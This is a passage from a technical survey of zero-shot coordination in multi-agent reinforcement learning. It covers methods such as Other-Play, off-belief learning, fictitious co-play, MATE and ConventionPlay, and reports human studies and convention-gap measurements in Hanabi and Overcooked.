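A large bonus makes agents erratic, so after training they always take their most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, raising *α* from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score fell only from 24.51 to 24.48. The best earlier cross-play score was 24.30. With four players, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

The method fails when a good plan depends on a reliable partner. Forkel and colleagues changed Cat and Dog so that Bob also gets 1 point for passing, and tested two penalties for removing the wall. With a penalty of 3 points, the agents learned the best plan for strangers, which is to remove the wall and earn 7. With a penalty of 8, removing the wall would still earn 2, but the agents learned to end the game for 1.

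This follows from the formula for the probabilities. One value of *α* that worked at the lower price was 8.3. At that value, a Bob who can see the animal names it correctly about 70% of the time during training, passes 24% of the time and names the wrong one 6% of the time, for an average payoff of 6.6. Alice can therefore expect 3.6 after paying 3 for the wall, which is better than 1, but −1.4 after paying 8. Bob will be reliable once training is over, but Alice learns her choice while he is still unreliable. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when *α* was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

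### Giving strangers a shared cue

Other-Play, off-belief learning and high entropy all discourage arbitrary choices, but when several options are identical, agents still need a way to choose the same one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from how people coordinate. Two people who have to pick the same card can look at the one they intend to pick and follow each other's gaze.

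An artificial agent's attention map, which shows how much weight its neural network gives to each part of an image, can stand in for gaze. In Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, each agent receives its partner's attention map from the previous step. Training rewards the agent for attending to relevant objects that its partner is about to attend to. MATE also shuffles the labels, as in Other-Play, so the agents can't just learn to look at the red card or the one on the left.

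The researchers tested this in a game with five cards. Two agents have seven steps to deliberate, then each privately picks a card. They earn a reward of 1 if they pick the same card. Self-play agents always matched their own copies but matched strangers only about one time in five, the rate expected by chance. Other-Play agents stayed at chance even with their own copies, and high entropy didn't raise matches with strangers above chance either. MATE agents matched their copies 87% of the time and strangers 82% of the time.

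The Other-Play agents couldn't observe anything about their partner, so they could not beat chance. The comparison shows that a visible cue helps, but not that attention is a better cue than others, such as seeing which card the partner points to. Agents also had to learn how to use the cue. When Benintendi and colleagues let agents see each other's attention but removed the reward for following it to relevant objects, the score fell to chance. When they removed the shuffling, agents matched their own copies perfectly but matched unfamiliar partners only at chance level.

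MATE also did best in a foraging game in which two agents have to reach the same apple, but the improvement was smaller in OvercookedV2. In Demo Cook Simple, it averaged 132 points in cross-play, compared with 125 for high entropy and 117 for Other-Play. The high-entropy result varied so much between runs that MATE's lead over it may be due to chance. The cooks' views overlapped in only about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how much the cue could help.

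To use MATE, designers need a program that detects the relevant objects during training. Their agents must also share attention maps in a form the other agents can read, which requires another agreement. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners.

### Too much convention and too little

An agent over-coordinates when it relies on a convention that its partner may not share, as when it uses the light with a stranger in Cat and Dog. Refusing to form a convention that would help is under-coordination. For example, if nine out of ten possible partners take "on" to mean cat, using the light would earn 20 × 0.9 − 10 = 8 points on average, and an agent that still removes the wall would give up an average of 3 points each time.

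OvercookedV2 shows how far methods that avoid arbitrary conventions can fall short. Gessler and colleagues tested Other-Play in this game by shuffling the recipe ingredients. They had to choose the symmetries specifically for the game because each kitchen layout has its own.

| OvercookedV2 layout | Other-Play, self-play | Other-Play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded Coordination Simple** | 122 | 4 |
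| **Grounded Coordination Ring** | 121 | −9 |
| **Test-Time Protocol Formation Simple** | 121 | −3 |
| **Test-Time Protocol Formation Wide** | 175 | −11 |
| **Demo Cook Simple** | 149 | 47 |
| **Demo Cook Wide** | 162 | 62 |

When paired with strangers, agents trained by Other-Play lost fewer points than agents trained by ordinary self-play, but in four layouts they did about as well as cooks who stand still. This was partly because the shuffling missed some symmetries. Benintendi and colleagues raised Other-Play's cross-play score in Demo Cook Simple from 47 to 117 by centring each agent's view on itself. With the original view, agents had developed extra conventions based on fixed positions in the kitchen.

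In the Test-Time Protocol Formation layouts, the cooks have to agree on a code while they play, so no fixed policy works with every stranger, and better shuffling wouldn't solve this. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to struggle there too, but they didn't test it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often introduce conventions during a game and that their method doesn't capture this.

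A convention can be worth forming even when partners play together only a few times. Suppose Alice and Bob play Cat and Dog ten times and learn after each round whether Bob's guess was right. Removing the wall every time earns 50. If Alice uses the light from the start, Bob's first guess earns 0 on average, but he learns from the result what her signal meant. If he then follows her code, they earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for an average total of 90. But if Alice also changes her code after a wrong guess, they mismatch again.

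## Learning to adapt to an unfamiliar partner

Bob can learn Alice's code in the ten-round version of Cat and Dog only because he assumes she will keep using it. Any agent that adapts to a stranger needs an assumption like this about how strangers behave.

Stone and colleagues judge an ad hoc teammate only by how well it does in teams it had no part in designing. The teammate knows the task and the range of teammates it might meet, but not which ones it will get. It also can't ask them to change, since some may be old programs that nobody can alter.

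Stone and colleagues use the example of a footballer who joins a casual game abroad without speaking the language. A good player soon moves to the middle of the field if the others are weaker, or takes a supporting role if they are better. They suggest building an agent with one way of playing for each class of teammate and a method for working out which class it has met.

### Identifying a partner from its moves

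Suppose a delivery robot often meets the same person in a corridor. They score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. The robot can also slow down and let the person choose a way past, which scores 0.7. Its designer has allowed for two types of people, a left type who keeps left 80% of the time and a right type who keeps right 80% of the time. The robot starts by giving each type a probability of 50%.

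After each meeting, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If *P*(*k*) is the probability of type *k*, and *πₖ*(*a*) is the chance that this type makes move *a*, then after seeing *a* the new probability is

*P*(*k* | *a*) = *P*(*k*) *πₖ*(*a*) / Σ *P*(*j*) *πⱼ*(*a*)

where the sum runs over all the types *j*. If the person keeps left, the probability of the left type becomes (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

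| Times the person has kept left | Probability of the left type | Chance of left next time | Robot's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.50 | 0.50 | Slow down |
| **1** | 0.80 | 0.68 | Slow down |
| **2** | 0.94 | 0.76 | Keep left |
| **3** | 0.98 | 0.79 | Keep left |

After one meeting, the person is much more likely to be the left type, but there is still a 20% chance that they are the right type. Keeping left would earn 0.8 if the robot were certain of the left type. With the remaining uncertainty, it earns only 0.68 on average, so slowing down is better. The robot does best by choosing the action with the highest average payoff across all the types, weighted by how likely each one is, rather than the best reply to the most likely type.

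A neural network with memory can learn to adapt to its partner without a list of partner types written by its designers. It can do this if it trains with many different partners and has to work out each time which one it has.

### Partners who don't fit

The robot does badly if the real person is not on its list. Suppose the person alternates between left and right, and the robot can't slow down. At the first meeting the robot guesses, and is right half the time. If it sees the person keep left, it keeps left at the second meeting, but the person keeps right. The evidence is now balanced, so the robot guesses again, and the cycle repeats. On average it matches the person at a quarter of meetings, while tossing a coin every time would match at half. If the robot can slow down, it always does so and earns 0.7, but it never discovers the pattern, which would let it earn 1.

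The robot adapts slowly to a person who changes habits. After ten meetings on the left, it calculates that the left type is about a million times as likely as the right type. If the person then switches to the right for good, the robot needs ten more meetings just to return to even odds.

Two robots that both adapt can get in each other's way. Suppose they need to choose the same side, each treats the other as a fixed type, and neither can slow down. If one goes left and the other right, each expects the other to repeat its move, so both switch sides and mismatch again. The evidence is then balanced, and both guess. Every mismatched guess therefore means two failed rounds, and on average the robots fail twice before they match. In Crawford and Haller's repeated game, players who toss coins until they match fail only once on average. If the robots instead break ties by copying the other's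 last move, they never match.

Stone and colleagues point out that even the simplest repeated games become hard to analyse when the teammate adapts too. The agent may then have to model a partner that is also modelling the agent.

### Training with imitations of people

One way to get realistic training partners is to copy real people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the standard version of Overcooked to test this. They recorded pairs of people playing and kept 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained a program on each half to imitate the players, a method called behavior cloning. They used one program as a training partner for a reinforcement-learning agent and kept the other for testing.

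Agents trained by self-play or in a group of AI partners did very well when paired with themselves but much worse when the test partner was an imitation of a human player. The agent that had practised with such an imitation did far better with the test partner.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with an imitation of people outscored both of the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. The self-play agents adapted poorly to their partners. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks walk around a central counter, their strategy usually relied on everyone going the same way round at a given stage of the task, so they kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

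The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around a stubborn agent. The imitations couldn't do this, so an agent trained with them had no chance to learn that a human partner might adapt to it.

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the imitations helped only because they behaved more randomly than self-play agents and so led the agent into more situations. They thought this unlikely, but a later experiment by Gessler and colleagues makes it look more plausible. In that experiment, practising from extra situations roughly doubled cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit without any human data. Those agents never played with people, though, so the question remains open.

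### Training with a varied population

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to do without recordings. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save a copy of each before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
2. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies, which no longer learn.

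The partners follow different conventions because they were trained with different random seeds, and they differ in skill because some are copies saved earlier in training. Since the partners can't change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

To see how much the earlier copies mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the finished ones. They counted soups delivered per game with partners that neither agent had met:

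| Test partner | Trained with all copies | Trained with finished copies only |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation of people** | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| **Varied self-play agents** | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| **Untrained agents** | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The finished copies already came from 32 seeds, so they should have covered a range of conventions. The earlier copies mostly added partners that moved around ineffectively or did nothing. Much of the benefit in Overcooked therefore probably comes from learning to cope with unskilled partners. That is useful with people, who stood still far more than self-play agents did.

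In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by several methods. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup overall, and people preferred it as a partner. It even did better than an agent trained with an imitation of people. However, Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded human games per kitchen to build their imitations from, so the result doesn't show that human data is useless.

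Later methods generate partners that differ more in how they solve the task. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), searches for partners that each play well with copies of themselves but badly with one another. In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, it was the only method whose average score exceeded 3.25, the score people got with an expert human partner. The people followed several conventions, so learning a single "human" one would not have been enough.

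Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalize the partners for entering some situations during training, so that they have to find another way to do the job. They tested this in a game where four agents start together and have to reach four different destinations. There are 24 equally good ways to divide the destinations.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
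|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary self-play** | 990 | 77 |
| **Fictitious co-play** | 987 | 236 |
| **State blocking** | 982 | 957 |

In Overcooked's Counter Circuit kitchen, Kang and colleagues found that agents trained with fictitious co-play scored about the same in self-play (103 points) as in cross-play (107). But ordinary self-play agents scored 158 with their own copies, so the small gap partly reflects weaker play. State blocking scored 246 in self-play and 168 in cross-play. It also got the highest scores in all five kitchens in a test with 40 people.

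### Why machine variety may miss human habits

A large population can still leave out the conventions that matter. A Hanabi code that gives each of the five colors its own meaning has 120 equally good versions, so 32 agents that each follow one version cover at most 32 of them. People may also use a convention that no self-play run would reach.

Reinforcement learning also removes habits that lower the score, even if people have them. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes picks up only tomatoes, but the fictitious co-play agent ignores this and adds onions, which ruins the soup. The person may dislike onions, in which case the two don't have exactly the same goal. But if choosing tomatoes is only a habit, they do have the same goal, and the agent has still failed to notice what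 its partner is doing.

Partially trained agents are not much like human beginners either. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) used a game in which one partner controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. In solo games, 20 people pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second on average, compared with 6.12 times for ordinary trained agents and 1.62 times for agents with human-like reaction delays and perceptual limits.

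Simmons and colleagues combined 22 such features into a measure of how much each group's play differed from human play. The ordinary agents scored 7.41 and the delayed ones 4.12. Two random halves of the human group typically differed by about 1.19, so the delayed agents were closer to people but still easy to distinguish from them.

The researchers then trained agents to work with different kinds of partner. A fictitious co-play agent averaged 280 points with new partners generated the same way as its training partners, but only 233 with partners generated in other ways. Agents trained with delayed partners did not show this drop, but delayed partners were also the hardest to play with. When both kinds of agent played with the same unfamiliar partners, neither did clearly better. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study with 100 people to test which training works better with humans.

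### A Hanabi test with human-like partners

Overcooked rewards agents for staying out of the way and doing the next useful thing. Hanabi depends much more on shared meanings, so it is a harder test of whether a varied population includes human conventions. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from a Hanabi website. They released only 3,079 of these games, but used the full collection to build four test partners hosted on their own server. Anyone can register an agent to play 1,000 games with these partners, but the partners can't be downloaded for training.

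The researchers first trained each test partner to imitate the recorded players. The imitations played badly in unfamiliar positions, and three-player teams of them scored 0 in about 70% of games. The researchers then improved the partners through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human style. Afterwards, fewer than 1% of games ended in a score of 0. In games they hadn't seen, the two-player partners' first choice still matched the human move 63% of the time, and the three-player partners' first choice matched it about 44% of the time.

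These are the average scores out of 25 with the test partners:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 21.04 | not tested |
| **Trained with an imitation of people** | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| **Fictitious co-play** | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| **Other-Play** | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| **Imitation improved by self-play** | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| **Ordinary self-play** | 10.16 | 6.34 |
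| **DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions** | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| **Imitation only** | 2.12 | 3.31 |

The best two-player agent used no human data. Fictitious co-play did better than ordinary self-play but far worse than off-belief learning, although its population had 144 members from 36 seeds. The varied population evidently did not prepare the agent well for how these people play Hanabi.

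The weak results for human data may partly reflect how little of it the agents had. When Dizdarević and colleagues made the imitation from the full collection, the agent trained with it scored 22.59 with two players and 18.80 with three, close to the 22.76 and 20.86 that the test partners scored among themselves. The agent trained with an imitation also had no memory in its network, which limited how much it could learn about a partner during a game.

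DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025, played only 100 games in each condition, and newer models are much stronger. No people took part in the test itself, and the recorded players all came from one website and followed the same published collection of strategies, called the H-group conventions. They combined these strategies in different ways, but an agent could score well with them and still confuse people new to the game.

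### Updating the guess during play

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) returns to the idea of partner types, but its method, TALENTS, learns the types from recorded games between AI agents. A neural network compresses each agent's behavior into a few numbers that help predict that agent's next moves. TALENTS then groups similar sets of numbers into types, generates partners of each type, and trains one agent to respond to all of them. During play, the trained agent gives more weight to types that predicted the partner's last move well and less to the others.

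It also accounts for partners who change. After each update, the program takes a small share of the total weight and spreads it equally over all the types, so no type is ever nearly ruled out. If the corridor robot did this with a 5% share, the right type would still have a weight of about 3% after many meetings on the left. If the person then switched sides, the robot would favor the right type after three meetings. Under the ordinary rule, it would need eleven meetings on the right to do so after only ten on the left.

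The researchers tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. TALENTS adjusted to the new partner, while a version without the sharing step kept treating the new partner like the old one and scored lower in the second half.

In a harder version of Overcooked, TALENTS averaged 842 points with unfamiliar AI partners in the most open kitchen, compared with 470 for an agent trained on the same population without the types. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the two scored about the same, 648 and 640. In Forced Coordination, TALENTS scored 57 and the other agent 79, perhaps because many of the partners generated for TALENTS were too unhelpful for it to learn the task well. In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other agents.

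The sharing rule is mathematically guaranteed to predict moves not much worse than the best-fitting types on the list, even if the partner changes type a few times. The guarantee doesn't extend to the number of points scored. If none of the types resembles the partner, even the best-fitting one may be a poor guide. TALENTS also acts on the single most likely type, which can be a mistake when there is little evidence, as in the corridor robot's second meeting.

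### Leading as well as following

An agent trained only with partners that never change their behavior learns to follow its partner, even one that would switch to something better. An early alternative was to let the better-informed partner teach. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a teacher and a learner take turns playing slot machines and share all the winnings. The teacher can play any of three machines and knows what each pays on average. The learner can play only the two worse ones, and always chooses whichever has paid more on average so far.

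Suppose the best machine averages 10, the second averages 8 and the third always pays 5. The second machine happened to pay 4 the one time the learner saw it played, so the learner keeps using the third. If the teacher plays the second machine once and it pays 8, the average the learner has seen rises to 6 and the learner switches. The team gives up about 2 points on the demonstration but gains about 3 each time the learner plays after that. *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) extended this work to games in which both partners move at once.

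In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train agents to find out whether a partner can be led. They start with self-play agents that each follow one convention, and group them by how well they work with the others. They then train a second set of agents that can each adapt to some of the conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both sets, so it has to discover what each partner can do.

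An agent can lose points by testing whether its partner will adapt. Suppose the partner starts with a convention that earns 6 points a round, another convention would earn 10 if both used it, and there are 20 rounds. Following the partner earns 120 points. The agent could instead play the better convention for three rounds, scoring nothing while it waits to see whether the partner switches. If the partner does, the total is 17 × 10 = 170. If not, the agent gives in and earns 17 × 6 = 102. Testing the partner has the higher expected score if the chance that the partner will switch is above about 26%.

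Sriraman and colleagues found the same trade-off in three simulated games. When some conventions were worth more than others, ConventionPlay typically scored 10–50% more than other methods with adaptable partners and 0–5% less with rigid ones. In a 20-round matching game, it spent three to six rounds testing a rigid partner, while most other agents gave in within three. (The cost was sometimes higher. In one version of a manufacturing game it scored 74 with rigid partners, compared with 81 for the best rival.)

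The largest gains came in that manufacturing game, in which two agents choose among several ways to build an object. In the version where every way had a different value, ConventionPlay scored 54 with adaptable partners and fictitious co-play scored 14. Many of the other agents got stuck because each side kept waiting for the other to commit. All the partners were simulated, and Sriraman and colleagues have not tested the method with people.

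If two agents both try to lead, a shared goal helps them coordinate as long as one convention is clearly best, because both will push towards it. If several conventions are equally good, the agents first need a way to decide which agent should lead.

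## What happens when people are the partners

Researchers usually judge a coordinating agent by its score. A human partner's opinion of the agent matters too, because people can stop listening to a partner they don't understand or refuse to work with it again. In 2021, Siu and colleagues measured both score and opinion in Hanabi, the card game in which players see every hand except their own.

The researchers recruited 29 adults. Each played three games with an Other-Play agent, which was trained to avoid arbitrary codes, and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules and uses common human conventions. The participants did not know which agent was which. The researchers expected them to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

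The scores did not differ significantly, but they varied so much that a test with 29 people could have missed a modest difference between the agents. People clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, found it more reliable and thought it was the better player. Three people reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with the Other-Play agent. Over three games they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the survey allowed.

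One person complained about the Other-Play agent's response to hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away." When people said that playing with this agent took little mental effort, it was often because they had given up trying to work with it.

The 19 more experienced players rated the Other-Play agent worse than the 10 less experienced ones did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. The difference is consistent with clashing conventions, since experienced players have more conventions for a partner to break. But experienced players are probably also better at noticing plain mistakes, and we can't tell from the ratings how much each explanation contributes.

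### Which agents people like

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with each of two agents, again without knowing which agents they were. The researchers treated the first game with each agent as practice, and combined people's answers about trust, predictability, mutual understanding and similar qualities into one teamwork rating per agent.

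They wanted to know whether games between AI agents could predict these ratings. The table shows the correlation between the teamwork rating and several measures of an agent's behavior, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. One of the eight agents moved at random, and it was so unlike the others that the researchers also calculated the correlations without it.

| Measure | All agents | Without the random agent |
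|---|---|---|
| **How closely an agent's move and its partner's next move are linked** | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| **Variety of the agent's moves** | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| **Variety of move-and-response pairs** | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| **Score in the games with people** | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| **How often it discards a card known to be playable** | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| **Score with its own copy** | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| **Score with unrelated AI agents** | 0.37 | 0.05 |

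The final score with people only weakly predicted how much they liked the agent. Without the random agent, it accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20² = 0.04). The link between an agent's move and its partner's next move accounted for about 11%. The researchers fitted a curve for that measure, so the correlation doesn't mean that a closer link is always better. Each measure taken from AI games also has only one value per agent, so the comparison is based on eight agents, and leaving one out changes some of the ranking.

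An agent's ability to play with unrelated AI agents, called cross-play, did not significantly predict people's ratings once the random agent was excluded. Other-Play and a related method, Any-Play, had the highest cross-play scores, but people gave both low ratings. Cross-play may therefore be a poor substitute for tests with people.

People could also press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the card was already known to be unplayable. Playing such a card is a bad move under any convention, so at least part of what people dislike in these agents is visible incompetence rather than unfamiliar conventions.

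The off-belief learning agents, which start from the literal meaning of hints, received some of the highest ratings. This showed that people can like a learned agent more than one with hand-written rules, which was still an open question in 2021. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings, although people in the earlier study had strongly preferred SmartBot. This may be because the earlier study included so many experienced players, since its novices had also rated the two agents about equally.

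### Measuring what a hint conveys

Scores and ratings don't show how much players read into each other's hints. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) proposed a way to measure this in Hanabi. For each card played, they calculate the probability that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

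In one of their examples, hints have told a player that a card is red or blue and that it is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or a blue 4. The player can subtract every copy that is on the stacks, in the discard pile or in the partner's hand, which leaves these possibilities:

| Copies the player can't see | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
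|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the hints reveal nothing about the rest of the hand, the card is equally likely to be any of these eight copies. Three of them are playable, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a player makes eight plays at this risk and only one fails, the actual failure rate is 12.5%, and the convention gap is 62.5 − 12.5 = 50 percentage points.

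The player in this example must have had more information than the hints literally gave. Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. They checked this with about two million simulated plays that met these conditions and found a gap of −0.01 points.

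However, a positive gap does not prove that a convention is arbitrary. A partner who prefers to point out playable cards will also produce a positive gap, because the choice of hint then conveys more than its literal content. The measure doesn't show whether the player understood that content or was just following a habit that suited the partner.

### People compared with agents

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to 425 two-player games by people on a public Hanabi website, and to off-belief learning agents playing with their own copies. The first level of these agents learns to read hints literally, and each later level can read more into them. (The gaps come from unrounded figures, so they can differ slightly from the other two columns.)

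| Players | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 points |
| **Level 2** | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 points |
| **Level 3** | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 points |
| **Level 4** | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 points |
| **Level 5** | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 points |
| **People** | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 points |

Level-1 agents mostly play cards that are safe on a literal reading. Higher-level agents play cards that look much riskier on that reading, yet their plays fail less often. The gap between how risky the plays look and how often they fail is even larger for people. A larger gap doesn't mean better play, though, since these people averaged 18.5 points a game and level 5 averages about 24.

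*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) breaks the gap down by situation. Most of level 5's gap comes from cards that an agent plays immediately after its partner has named their color. A color hint reveals nothing directly about rank, so on a literal reading these plays should fail 41.1% of the time. They fail only 0.8% of the time because, at this level, a color hint in effect marks a card as playable. People use color hints in much the same way, and their gap in this situation is almost identical.

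To measure how much the convention contributed to the score, Fukushima and Puphal stopped both agents from playing a card right after a color hint. The average score fell by about 2 points. The hint still worked, but more slowly, because the agents often played the same cards a turn later. When the researchers banned all plays of cards known only by color, the score fell by 5.8 points. They didn't retrain the agents, and retrained agents might have found other ways to pass on the information.

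### Hints about one card that point to another

People differ most from the agents when a hint about one card leads them to play a different one. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a player received a color hint about one card and immediately played another that they had no hint about. Based on the literal information in the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 very rarely makes such plays, and those it makes succeed little more often than the literal information predicts.

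These plays match a convention called the finesse, in which a player hints about one card to get the partner to play another from an agreed position. In a simplified example, every stack has reached 1, and a player's newest card is the red 2 and an older card is the red 3. The partner points out the 3. No 3 is playable yet, so the player wonders why the partner mentioned it. If both follow the rule that the missing card must be in the newest position, the player can play the 2 without a hint about it, which makes the 3 playable next turn.

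The reasoning suggests that a missing card is somewhere in the hand, but without the rule about position, the player wouldn't know which card to play.

None of the five agent levels learned to use hints in this way. One possible explanation, according to Fukushima and Puphal, is off-belief learning, in which an agent interprets past moves as if a fixed earlier policy had made them. If that policy never used a hint about one card to signal another, training gives the next level no reason to look for such a signal. Fukushima and Puphal haven't tested a training method that removes this restriction.

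The human players didn't work out the finesse during play either. Their online community writes down its conventions and teaches them to new members, so the results describe trained players, not people in general. A second set of games, which Dizdarević and colleagues released for their Hanabi challenge, showed the same pattern but came from the same website.

The shared training helps explain how well strangers did. Some pairs met only once in the collection, and neither player appeared in more than two games. These pairs had a convention gap of 22.1 points, not far below the overall figure for people, though they may have played together elsewhere. Level-1 agents from separate training runs had a gap of 1.2 points when they played together. Those agents can cooperate because they hardly need conventions, while the people had learned the same conventions before they met.

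### Reading too much into a hint

Coordination can fail when only one partner follows a convention. Fukushima and Puphal paired a level-5 agent with a level-1 agent, which chooses hints mainly for their literal content. When the level-5 agent played a card immediately after a color hint, the play failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when its partner was a copy of itself. The mixed pair averaged 19.3 points, while two level-1 agents averaged 21.1. The level-5 agent over-coordinated by relying on a meaning that its partner hadn't intended.

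Something similar seems to happen to people. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 published games between people and three rule-based agents. Two agents, Full and Intentional, choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. The third, Outer, gives hints that convey a lot of information, without accounting for how the person will respond.

| Agent partner | Predicted failure of people's plays | Actual failure | Convention gap |
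|---|---|---|---|
| **Full** | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 points |
| **Intentional** | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 points |
| **Outer** | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 points |

People took similar risks with all three agents but lost far more cards with Outer. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other agents' hints did, but only 44% of the cards they pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. When people responded to one of Outer's hints by playing a card, the play failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for each of the other agents. This is most likely because many people took a hint to mean "play this card", which is a good rule with most human partners but not with Outer.

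All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger convention gap with Full, so differences in skill between the players can't explain the result. Comparing the same people's games with each partner is also safer than comparing overall averages, because two enthusiasts contributed more than half of all the human plays. The comparison doesn't prove what people were thinking. Researchers could test that by telling some players how Outer chooses its hints and seeing whether they stop losing cards.

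### Cooking with live partners

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, compared six trained agents by having 73 people play the kitchen game Overcooked with each of them. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, extends fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a varied group of partners. It also varies the kitchens, so the agent sometimes faces unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar layouts. The agent must also predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's moves.

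People played in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average score in both, although it had never trained in either. Four of the other five agents had trained in those kitchens. People also rated Cross-Environment Co-Play as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other agents.

The agent could predict people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. The agent's internal estimate of a person's skill loosely matched how experienced the person said they were. With an unskilled simulated partner, it sometimes changed its plan to make sure at least one soup was cooked.

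Part of its success may therefore come from adjusting to partners' skill rather than learning their conventions. A simpler test, in which two simulated agents had to go to the same one of two goals, gives better evidence about conventions. Agents that had trained with varied locations but only with copies of themselves did well in new places with familiar partners. In new places with new partners, they earned about half as much as agents trained by the new method. Varied environments were evidently not enough to stop agents from forming habits that new partners didn't share.

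Zhang and colleagues had no human pairs for comparison. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) included them in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, although their main aim was to demonstrate software for running such experiments. Eighteen pairs of people played 20 rounds together, and another 23 people each played 20 rounds with an agent trained by self-play. The human pairs improved steadily, while the human-agent pairs showed no significant change.

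In a human pair, both partners can learn. This agent stayed the same for all 20 rounds, so only the person could adapt. People gradually took over more of the deliveries from the agent, but the team didn't deliver any more dishes. McDonald and Gonzalez think people probably kept learning, but that their progress didn't show in the number of dishes delivered because the agent could do most of the work alone.

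Private conventions were probably not the main obstacle here. The experiment used the Cramped Room kitchen, where Gessler and colleagues found that separately trained agents did almost as well together as with their own copies. The agent delivered about 7.5 dishes a round with its copy and substantially fewer with people. That gap could be largely due to how quickly and accurately people play. McDonald and Gonzalez also recruited the two groups separately and tested only one agent, so the contrast is more a reason for further experiments than a general result about human-AI teams.

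Adding a second person makes the task harder for an agent, because the people may already be coordinating with each other. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested this with ten people who each played with an agent and ten pairs who played with an agent as a third teammate. Nobody was allowed to talk. During training, their method rewards an agent for moves, such as handing over a needed ingredient, that make a teammate more likely to follow up with an important move.

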